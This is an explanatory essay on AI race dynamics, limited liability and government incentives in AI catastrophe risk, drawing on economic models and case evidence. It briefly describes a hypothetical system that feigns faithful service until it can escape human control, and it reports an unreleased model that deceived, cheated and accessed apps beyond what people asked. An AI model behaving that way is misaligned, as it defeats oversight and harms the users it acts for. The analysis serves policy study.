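An AI disaster might stop well short of extinction. Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance. If each life is valued at $10 million, the harm from the deaths alone would be $10 trillion. If all the deaths were in the United States, an American shareholder would have about a 0.3% chance of being among them. For her, avoiding a 1% chance of the disaster would be worth about $300 in reduced risk to her own life, compared with $100,000 for avoiding a 1% chance of extinction. She would very probably survive the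 disaster with her savings intact, so limited liability would protect her just as it does after an oil spill.

Nobody has reliable odds for a disaster that kills a million people or for one that kills everyone, but the first looks much easier to cause. An engineered virus or an attack on power grids could kill a million people without causing extinction. If most of the danger comes from disasters like these, the extinction argument is correct but applies to only a minority of the danger.

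Many precautions also make both a million deaths and extinction less likely, including secure storage, close monitoring and tests of whether a model helps with bioweapons. Trout, who considers extinction uninsurable, expects reducing the risk of smaller catastrophes to reduce extinction risk to the extent that the two are correlated.

This gives limited liability an indirect effect on extinction. In the earlier example of a $10,000 billion harm, the company with $1,000 billion at stake left a 0.5% chance of disaster instead of 0.05%. If one in ten such disasters killed everyone, the company's insufficient care would add 0.045 percentage points to the risk of extinction, or 3.6 million deaths on average.

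Precautions against smaller harms only partly overlap with precautions against catastrophe. Weil describes a system that pretends to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control. A company could train away every small, visible failure in such a system without reducing the worst danger. It could also cut its expected damages by turning away risky customers, but that would not stop a system from escaping the company's own laboratory.

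Limited liability also affects whether people invest, long before any disaster. Building AI takes huge sums, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it sold shares to the public. Suppose shareholders had to cover a company's unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings. If a company worth $2,000 billion did $10,000 billion of harm, $8,000 billion would be left unpaid, and someone with $8,300 of its shares would owe $33,200 on top of losing the shares.

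An investor who put the chance of that at 0.5% would expect to pay $166, or 2% of her investment, and would probably still buy. At 10% she would expect to pay $3,320, or 40%, and probably wouldn't buy. So the change would cost a company the most money if investors believed the warnings in its prospectus. With less money, AI companies would buy less computing power and reach the self-improvement threshold later, leaving more time for safety research, even though no court could collect damages for extinction.

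Any estimate of how much less they would raise is a guess. Google can pay for much of its AI work with profits from its other businesses, and a government that wanted the technology might make up the difference.

The extinction argument also assumes that the owners die before they can enjoy their gains, but humans might lose control slowly. Grace thinks that in many scenarios the harm would arrive decades after the decisions that caused it. She imagines a client who can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. He believes that AI systems are gradually taking power from people, but he hires the AI anyway because his own choice would hardly change that. The owners of the AI company might collect profits from clients like him for 25 years and enjoy the money until they die.

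Removing limited liability would do little about that, because the victims would have to prove which company caused a change that thousands of companies and millions of customers had brought about together. Weil accepts that liability law handles long chains of causation badly. The harm may also come quickly, at a time when most of today's founders would expect to be alive. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

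## How a race changes the value of being careful

Competition can make a company neglect safety even when its losses aren't capped. Researchers have built several models of how this happens and what could prevent it.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Later papers on AI races still build on the short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

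Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the reduction also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1.

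With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Each team in the larger race is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be.

Knowing more makes things worse here. These are the chances of disaster for the same *µ* and *e*:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
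|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety, and a strong team that knows a rival is close behind has to do the same to stay ahead.

But adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be strong and have little need to take risks. At *µ* = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

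Nothing in this model depends on company law. The teams could be companies, universities or armies.

### What a careful company gives up

In the earlier example of a $1,000 billion disaster, full care cost $6.9 billion. It cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%, which reduced expected harm by $15 billion.

Now suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth $500 billion, and each has a 50% chance of winning. Full care takes time, which lowers a company's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of $50 billion. This raises the total cost of care to $56.9 billion, so even a company that would pay for all the harm it caused would skip it. The harm would have to exceed about $3.8 trillion for full care to be worth its cost.

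When losses are capped, the size of the harm may not affect how careful a company is. Full care saves a company 1.5% of whatever it can lose, so a company with less than $3.8 trillion at stake would skip full care however large the disaster might be.

Much shorter delays have the same effect. The fully liable company would take full care only if doing so lowered its chance of winning by less than about 1.6 percentage points. The company with $500 billion at stake would accept a drop of only about 0.1 points.

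If both companies are careful, neither falls behind. The table gives each company's expected profit in billions of dollars, assuming each pays only for disasters its own system causes.

| Most each company can lose | Neither takes care | Both take care | It takes care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | 230.0 | 238.1 | 188.1 |
| $500 billion | 240.0 | 240.6 | 190.6 |
| $250 billion | 245.0 | 241.9 | 191.9 |

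No company in the table is careful on its own. But two fully liable companies would each gain $8.1 billion from a rule forcing both to be careful. With $500 billion at stake, the gain shrinks to $0.6 billion. With $250 billion at stake, both would lose money under the rule and have reason to lobby against it. In a race this expensive, limited liability hardly affects what a company does by itself, but it affects whether the company wants a common rule.

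### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

In that example, a company suffers only from its own accidents, but a real catastrophe would also hurt the loser of the race. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that this shared harm removes the deterrent altogether. Tan revised the paper in May 2026 and renamed it *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

Two players, which Tan describes as sovereign states, can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and yields a prize worth *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

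- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Suppose the prize is worth $1,000 billion, deployment costs $100 billion, the chance of ruin is 10%, ruin would cost each side $10,000 billion, and the loser gets nothing. The side that deploys first expects to gain $900 billion from the prize, lose $1,000 billion from the risk of ruin and pay $100 billion to deploy, a net loss of $200 billion. The other side expects to lose $1,000 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each side does $800 billion better by deploying first than by letting the other side do so.

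If ruin cost $20,000 billion, each side would expect to lose another $1,000 billion, and going first would still be $800 billion better. The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player therefore deploys whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which is $111 billion here.

Deployment is worthwhile in itself for the leader only if the prize *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), or $1,222 billion. Tan calls the range from $111 billion to $1,222 billion the suicide region, because both players will deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. A planner who added up both players' losses would wait until the prize reached $2,333 billion. A worse catastrophe widens the suicide region, because it raises the $1,222 billion and $2,333 billion thresholds but not the $111 billion one.

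Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to avoid the war, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In the AGI race, waiting offers no protection if the rival goes ahead.

Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would slow the race. A blackout caused by a runaway AI might persuade both sides that ruin would be twice as costly as they had thought, but in the model that cost cancels out, whatever its size. The blackout might also make them less confident that AGI would be safe, which would reduce the advantage of going first. If *π* fell from 90% to 50%, that advantage would fall from $800 billion to $400 billion, but they would still race unless *π* fell below 10%. Tan allows that a severe enough shock could lead governments to change the payoffs themselves.

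### Making the winner pay, or share

A liability *D*ₚ that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system would change the leader's incentives. If the loser's payoff is zero, the leader deploys only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*ₚ)/*π*. The planner's threshold is (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, so the two thresholds are equal when *D*ₚ = 2*D*, which is $20,000 billion in the example.

The leader has to face a liability of twice *D*, the loss of one player, because its own loss doesn't discourage it from deploying. It would suffer that loss even if it waited and its rival deployed, so the liability has to cover both players' losses. With a liability of only *D*, the leader wouldn't deploy at a loss to itself, but it would still ignore the harm to its rival. The December 2025 version of the paper has a different formula, which gives a threshold of zero in a winner-takes-all race. That can't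 be right, because such a race has a suicide region when there is no liability.

Nobody could sue after extinction, so Tan would require the leader to put up the money beforehand, in escrow or through a bond. The leader would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post 2*D* to cover global ruin, and expects deposits to work best against disasters that people survive.

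The deposit may not need to be as large as the formula implies. In the formula, the leader pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, but under the proposal the leader would forfeit the deposit for any uncertified deployment. A certain loss of $2,000 billion deters as much as a 10% chance of losing $20,000 billion. Still, almost no company could raise even $2,000 billion.

Ordinary liability reduces the advantage of going first far less, partly because of limited liability. A company worth $1,000 billion can't pay more than that, so a 10% chance of having to pay the full amount would only reduce its advantage from $800 billion to $700 billion.

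The other remedy in the paper is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Matching the planner's threshold in the example would require giving the loser 47.6% of the prize. With an equal split, nobody would go first, since the leader alone pays for deployment. Tan would rather err toward sharing too much, because people can recover from a delay but not from global ruin.

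Sharing the prize would also reduce the liability needed to match the planner's choice, from $20,000 billion to $9,500 billion if the loser got a quarter.

### When there are too many racers

Tan's players choose when to deploy, while the companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) choose how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. Devoting more resources to speed raises a company's chance of being first but leaves less for making its system safe. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

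The economists find that each company expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, they all expect to lose but race anyway.

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, AGI brings a $1,000 billion prize with 90% probability, and otherwise a catastrophe that costs each company $2,000 billion. With four equal companies, each expects $225 billion from the prize and a $200 billion loss from the catastrophe, for a net gain of $25 billion. A fifth company reduces each one's share of the expected prize to $180 billion, so each expects a net loss of $20 billion. None of them gains by quitting, because the others would still impose the $200 billion expected loss on it. In the full model, the danger also rises with the number of companies, so it would take fewer companies to turn the expected gain into a loss.

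Mergers could make AGI safer by reducing the number of competitors. The effect of limiting computing power depends on how many companies there are. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer below a critical number of companies and more dangerous above it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches.

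In the model, the race could also be slowed in two ways without mergers. If one company can credibly commit to more safety, its rivals should slow down too. A public developer that put safety ahead of speed could have the same effect, though this assumes that a government would run its project that way.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about commitments by a single company. Gan models three AI labs during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

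Gan also tries to separate the effect of the race for the prize from the effect of each lab counting only its own share of the danger. The starting scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, against 4.1% under the common rule. Removing the prize closes more than 90% of that gap. Liability could still matter, because the two causes multiply each other, so the share of the gap each one explains depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the gap. That implies that making every lab count the whole danger to all the labs would close roughly 60% of the gap by itself, even with the prize still there.

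These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan set the strength of the contest to make the labs race as fast as the scenario assumed, so part of the result is built in. Even the common rule counts only the labs' own losses and leaves out everyone else's.

At the end of September 2026, five American AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to a White House accord on superintelligence that commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so a lab that signed it still has as much to gain from hurrying.

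### Whether the rival will go ahead

Tan's result depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy at the same risk. In the example, a player that deploys expects to lose $200 billion. If it waits, it expects to lose $1,000 billion multiplied by the chance that its rival deploys, so it should wait if it puts that chance below 20%. If ruin would cost $20,000 billion instead, it should wait if it puts the chance below 60%, and at $80,000 billion, below 90%. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter deployment, unless each side is sure that the other will deploy.

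So it matters whether rivals can see and respond to each other's choices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing a technology until they stop for good. The danger depends only on how far the leader has gone. Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a company's profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of a disaster that ends them. The company should stop if its rival stops. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because once one has stopped, the other also prefers to stop. If they find out slowly enough, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

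In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the companies can also pause while safety research catches up and resume later. If the risk of disaster is low, they race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back together, and if the risk is high enough, only holding back is stable. A company that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Transparency therefore helps in this model, but it hurts in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to the others.

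In this later model, companies lose only their future profits in a disaster, which is close to what limited liability does for owners who survive. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also bore some of the losses to society. With a cap on losses, the danger must be greater before rivals are willing to hold back together, and this is probably the clearest way a cap makes a race worse.

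AI leaders' statements fit this picture better than they fit Tan's. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In September, Amodei publicly called for slowing frontier AI development, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. Critics of government intervention to slow AI warned that it might mostly protect the leading companies from competition.

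The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, and a company that comes second this year may still do very well. In Tan's example, going first still pays when the loser gets 40% of the prize, so the race continues. But in the $1,000 billion example, a prize for second place makes care much cheaper. If the winner got $300 billion and the loser $200 billion, a 10-point lower chance of winning would cost $10 billion instead of $50 billion. A fully liable company would then gain from being careful once the harm exceeded about $1.1 trillion, rather than $3.8 trillion. The assumption may become more accurate near the self-improvement threshold, if a small lead there compounds.

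### A model that OpenAI did not release

A recent decision by OpenAI suggests that AI companies don't always put speed ahead of safety. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

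But holding the model back probably did OpenAI little harm. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If holding the model back reduced OpenAI's chance of winning the race by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even the company with $500 billion at stake in the example would have made the same choice.

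Much of the harm from releasing the model would also have fallen on OpenAI. Customers whose AI lies to them and opens their apps without permission can sue or go to a competitor, and OpenAI could afford to pay them. Tan assumes that a disaster hurts both rivals equally, which makes sense for extinction but not for a faulty product. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) noted that Altman had joined calls for slower AI development a few weeks before, so releasing the model would also have been somewhat embarrassing.

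So the decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up some revenue when its tests go badly, but weak evidence about how it would treat a risk that falls mostly on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little evidence so far on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term. A company that cancels a release can also keep training its next model, and the race to the self-improvement threshold takes place mostly inside the companies. Stopping the training of its strongest system while its rivals carried on would be a much harder test for a company.

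## Whether governments bear more of the cost than companies do

In the case against limited liability, AI companies are compared with a government that counts the whole national loss. In the example, that government has $1,000 billion at stake, spends $6.9 billion on care and refuses to build the $10 billion system. Real governments lose a great deal in a disaster, but the people who run them may not lose much themselves.

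### Why a state can't walk away

American governments at all levels collect roughly a quarter of the national income in tax. A disaster that destroyed $1 trillion of income would therefore cost them about $250 billion in lost tax revenue, before any spending on hospitals or rebuilding.

Governments would also pay for much of the rebuilding. The US federal government didn't create the coronavirus, but it still bought vaccines and sent people cheques. A company pays only after its victims have identified it, sued it and proved that it caused the harm. A government pays even if nobody works out who was to blame, which could easily happen with AI. A government also can't use bankruptcy to escape these costs. It can stop paying its lenders, as Argentina did in 2001, but it still has to govern the same people afterwards.

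Even a government that cared only about revenue would refuse some gambles that shareholders like. In an earlier example, a company could choose a safe plan that left it worth $300 billion, or a faster plan with a 95% chance of $340 billion and a 5% chance of doing $1,000 billion of harm. On average, the faster plan earns the owners an extra $23 billion and costs society $12 billion. A treasury with a quarter share in everyone's gains and losses would lose $3 billion on average, so it would prefer the safe plan.

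This works only if the treasury also pays just a quarter of the cost of precautions, as it roughly does when it regulates a private company. The company spends the $6.9 billion on precautions, and the treasury loses about $1.7 billion in tax on the company's profits. If the government builds the system itself, it pays the full $6.9 billion but still bears only a quarter of the harm. If it considered only its budget, it would spend nothing, like the company with $250 billion at stake.

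### What a careful government would spend

Governments also count their citizens' deaths as a cost, at least officially. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of extinction is worth $34 trillion to Americans, more than the United States produces in a year.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) works out how much of its income a country should spend to lower such a risk. His baseline counts only people alive today, so a government would not need to care about future generations to accept the answer. He finds the point at which another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. If *s* is the share of income spent, then

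*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *δ* is the risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and an *η* of only 0.01, the country should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

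Jones's main scenario has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this scenario is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, about $4.6 trillion a year for the United States, even though this lowers the risk only to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random ones. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs gave at least 1%. A third gave zero, mainly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

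Actual budgets are far below this. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, about 0.004% of its GDP. Congress gave the American equivalent up to $10 million in 2024, while 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion. Other agencies also pay for some safety research, but closing the gap would take an extraordinary amount of it.

Governments don't seem to weigh their citizens' lives as Jones's model assumes, unless they disagree with its inputs. Under Jones's main assumptions, the best level of spending to reduce AI risk falls to zero when the risk is about 0.25%, so an official who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 0.1% could justify spending nothing.

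The pandemic shows that countries can make large sacrifices to save lives. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But it did so after people had begun dying, which would be too late to prevent extinction.

### Harm that falls abroad

A national government has much less reason to count foreigners' losses than its own citizens'. Suppose the $1,000 billion of harm is worldwide and each country suffers in proportion to its economy. The United States produces about 26% of the world's output, so a government that counted only American losses would count $260 billion. If most of the harm fell at home, as it would after an attack on the American power grid, the government might count 80% of it, or $800 billion.

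| Share of the harm the government counts | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.9 billion | 0.5% | $11.9 billion |
| 80% | $5.8 billion | 0.6% | $12.1 billion |
| 26% | $0.2 billion | 1.9% | $19.4 billion |

The government that counts 80% of the harm does nearly as well as one that counts all of it. It refuses to build the $10 billion system because it expects to bear $10.8 billion of the cost. The government that counts 26% expects to bear only $5.2 billion, so it builds the system. A government refuses only if it counts at least 68% of the harm.

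Smaller economies have even less at stake. China produces about 17% of the world's output and Britain about 3%. In this example, any country with less than 25% spends nothing on care. Some AI companies are now worth far more than $260 billion. If foreign victims could collect from such a company, it would have more reason to take care than its own government would.

Extinction is different because even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have ample reason to prevent it. A 1% risk of extinction costs Americans $34 trillion, which is only about 4% of the cost to the world but still more than any precaution is likely to cost. National selfishness therefore matters most for worldwide disasters that humanity would survive.

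### Leaders pay in votes

The reasoning above treats a government as a single person who feels the nation's losses, but particular officials make its decisions. Levinson (2000) argues in *Making Government Pay* that officials respond to political incentives, not market ones. He was writing about compensation for people whose constitutional rights the government has violated. If a city pays damages for a policeman's brutality, the money comes from taxpayers, so the mayor cares about the payment only if voters do.

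Having to pay damages still influences politicians a little, because they can't spend the same money on schools or tax cuts. But the influence is weak and depends on what voters notice. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated in 2009 that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness saved about $15 of later damage, yet they found that American voters reward a president's party for disaster relief and not for preparedness. A president who prevents an AI disaster may also get no credit, because voters won't see the harm that was avoided.

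Politicians are also judgment-proof in a sense, because voters can punish them only so much. For a president, losing the next election by a landslide is not much worse than losing it narrowly. A disaster that kills 10,000 people may end a career as surely as one that kills a million, so a leader who thinks only of re-election has no extra reason to fear the larger one.

Suppose full care lowers the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%, and the president would certainly lose her job after a disaster. Full care then raises her chance of keeping her job by 1.5 percentage points. But it also takes time, which adds 10 points to the chance that a rival country gets ahead. If voters would remove her half the time when that happens, the delay lowers her chance of keeping her job by 5 points. She therefore skips full care, and she would do the same if the disaster were ten times as large.

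Leaders also have less reason to worry about disasters that would happen after they leave office. If a disaster is equally likely in each of the next 20 years and a leader has five years left in office, three-quarters of the risk falls after she leaves. Dictators often expect to stay in power longer, which gives them more reason to worry about harm far in the future, but they can also hide who caused it.

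Many government leaders care about more than their jobs. They have families, and some worry about how historians will judge them. Founders of AI companies have the same motives.

### Public plants and private plants

Some evidence on whether governments are more careful than companies comes from industries where both do the same work under the same rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities under American environmental law. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities subject to the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013.

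They used regressions to compare similar facilities, controlling for such things as past violations, the local economy, the state and the year. In every comparison the public ones broke the rules more often:

| Violation | How much more common at public facilities |
|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules | 9% |
| Serious, often persistent breaches of clean air rules | 20% |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14% |
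| Failure to test water or report the results | 29% |

Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals that broke clean air rules than to fine private ones that did. They were 3% less likely to take formal enforcement action against public water utilities than against private ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro think the reason is political. A private utility can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public one may have to persuade elected officials to raise water rates. Fining a public utility is also awkward, because the money comes from the people the regulator is trying to protect. And a regulator can threaten to close a private firm, but the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly close the US Navy.

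The differences are small in absolute terms, since about 5% of the power plants and hospitals were serious violators in a typical year and a 20% increase would raise that to about 6%. When Konisky and Teodoro looked at every type of facility covered by the clean air rules, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Most of the public plants and water utilities belonged to cities, counties and other local bodies, which may have much tighter budgets than a national AI project would. The federal government ran only 15 of the power plants.

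The study also measures routine rule-breaking, which may have little to do with catastrophe. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that public ownership by itself makes people careful. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky also suggested stronger incentives and more help for public agencies, and he did not conclude that governments should sell everything.

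American nuclear power provides a test of how the profit motive affects safety. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sell electricity at market prices. The utilities had charged prices set by regulators, which largely covered their costs however well they ran the plants. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, although many people had feared that the new owners would cut corners.

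In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. This is probably because a reactor earns a lot of money when it is running and none when it is shut, so the new owners wanted to avoid problems that would shut it down.

The improvement may have been much smaller than that. Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected several problems with the data and methods in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. They found a weaker effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect when they excluded 2008 and 2009. So the sales probably did not harm routine safety and may have improved it somewhat.

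This result doesn't show that private owners are safer than governments, since the sellers were mostly private utilities. It is also weak evidence about meltdowns, which happen too rarely to measure. Hausman warns that limited liability gives plant owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that the result probably depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. AI companies have no such regulator, and one of their systems could go wrong without interrupting their revenue.

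### What states did in secret

The closest precedent for an AI company asking whether its next system will kill everyone comes from a government project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the air and burn up the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was almost certainly impossible, because the burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

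Teller and two others set out the full calculation in a secret 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test. They agreed with Bethe, but said the argument was complicated, lacked good experimental support and deserved more work.

The physicists were right to take the danger seriously. They would have died with everyone else, which probably made them more careful than any loss to the US Treasury did. But a small group accepted the remaining risk for the whole world, and nobody outside it could check their calculations. Many of the physicists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wasn't close to having one, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned for that reason.

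After the war, governments took risks with their own citizens. In March 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Officials told Americans living downwind of the Nevada test site that they were safe. In the 1990s government scientists estimated that radioactive iodine from the tests there would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers. Because the cancers appeared years later and looked like any others, the officials who ordered the tests faced almost no consequences for them.

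In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Admitting the truth would have exposed an illegal weapons programme, so the lie lasted until Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor's power surged when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. Soviet engineers had seen the flaw in the control rods at another plant three years earlier but hadn't fixed it, and the operators didn't know how dangerous it was. Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote that the accident was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse. Few companies have ever had as much to lose as the Soviet state did, but the loss fell on the state as a whole, while an engineer who reported bad news risked his own career.

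We can't judge from these cases how often states are careless, because we remember the ones that went wrong. Companies also hide dangers from the public, but a government can keep a mistake secret more easily because it can make talking about it a crime.

### One national project or several companies

Some people want the American government to take over the development of AGI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A single project would at least end the race between American companies. In the example of two companies competing for a $500 billion prize, care was expensive mainly because it lowered a company's chance of winning, and that cost would disappear if the two companies became one.

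A government would again have a reason to skip care if another country were in the race. A government that counts 80% of the $1,000 billion of harm gains $12 billion from the lower risk of disaster and pays $6.9 billion for care, a net gain of $5.1 billion. If beating its rival were worth $500 billion, it would skip full care when that care lowered its chance of winning by more than about one percentage point. A government that feared for its survival might value winning at $5,000 billion, and would then skip full care to avoid losing more than about a tenth of a point. Tan's model of shared ruin, in which both players go ahead at an expected loss, is a model of states, not companies.

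The research organisation Forethought set out the main arguments for and against a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It expects one project to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also slow separate companies down and rivals sometimes compete on safety. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to stop and test. But China might respond by pooling its own, and a government that had justified the project as a race against China would find it politically hard to pause.

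Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give a small group too much power. That group might use the system to seize control of the country, and fewer people outside the project would have the knowledge and incentive to expose wrongdoing. Forethought is very uncertain about this, and says its conclusion might change if AI takeover were much more likely than it assumes, or if only a central project could keep the technology from being stolen.

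Forethought's worry involves a risk that the $1,000 billion example leaves out. A government that controlled the country's most powerful AI might no longer have to face voters. Whatever care its leaders took because they feared losing an election would then disappear.

AI Impacts (2016) applied a classification by the economist Scott Barrett, who sorts global problems by what solving them requires, to the same problem. One capable country can deflect an asteroid for everybody, and has good reason to. Nuclear disarmament requires every armed country to hold back, and each is tempted not to. Working out how to make AI safe resembles deflecting an asteroid, so a government might well pay for the research if no one else were racing, but not rushing to use AI for national advantage resembles disarmament.

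### What Beijing and Washington have said

Officials in both countries now talk about the danger. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing's AI safety framework warns of AI development that accelerates itself.

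Thorbecke adds that Chinese researchers and policymakers have acknowledged the risks. She wants both countries to slow the race and give their companies and researchers direct channels for sharing safety information.

According to Thorbecke, Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. So a Chinese official can take the danger seriously and still suspect that an American proposal to slow down is a trick.

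In 2023 President Biden ordered companies that trained very large models to tell the government about their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House accord of September 2026 moved American policy back towards oversight, but it had no penalties. If either government accepted a delay that hurt its own interests, that would be better evidence of caution.

### When states are more careful

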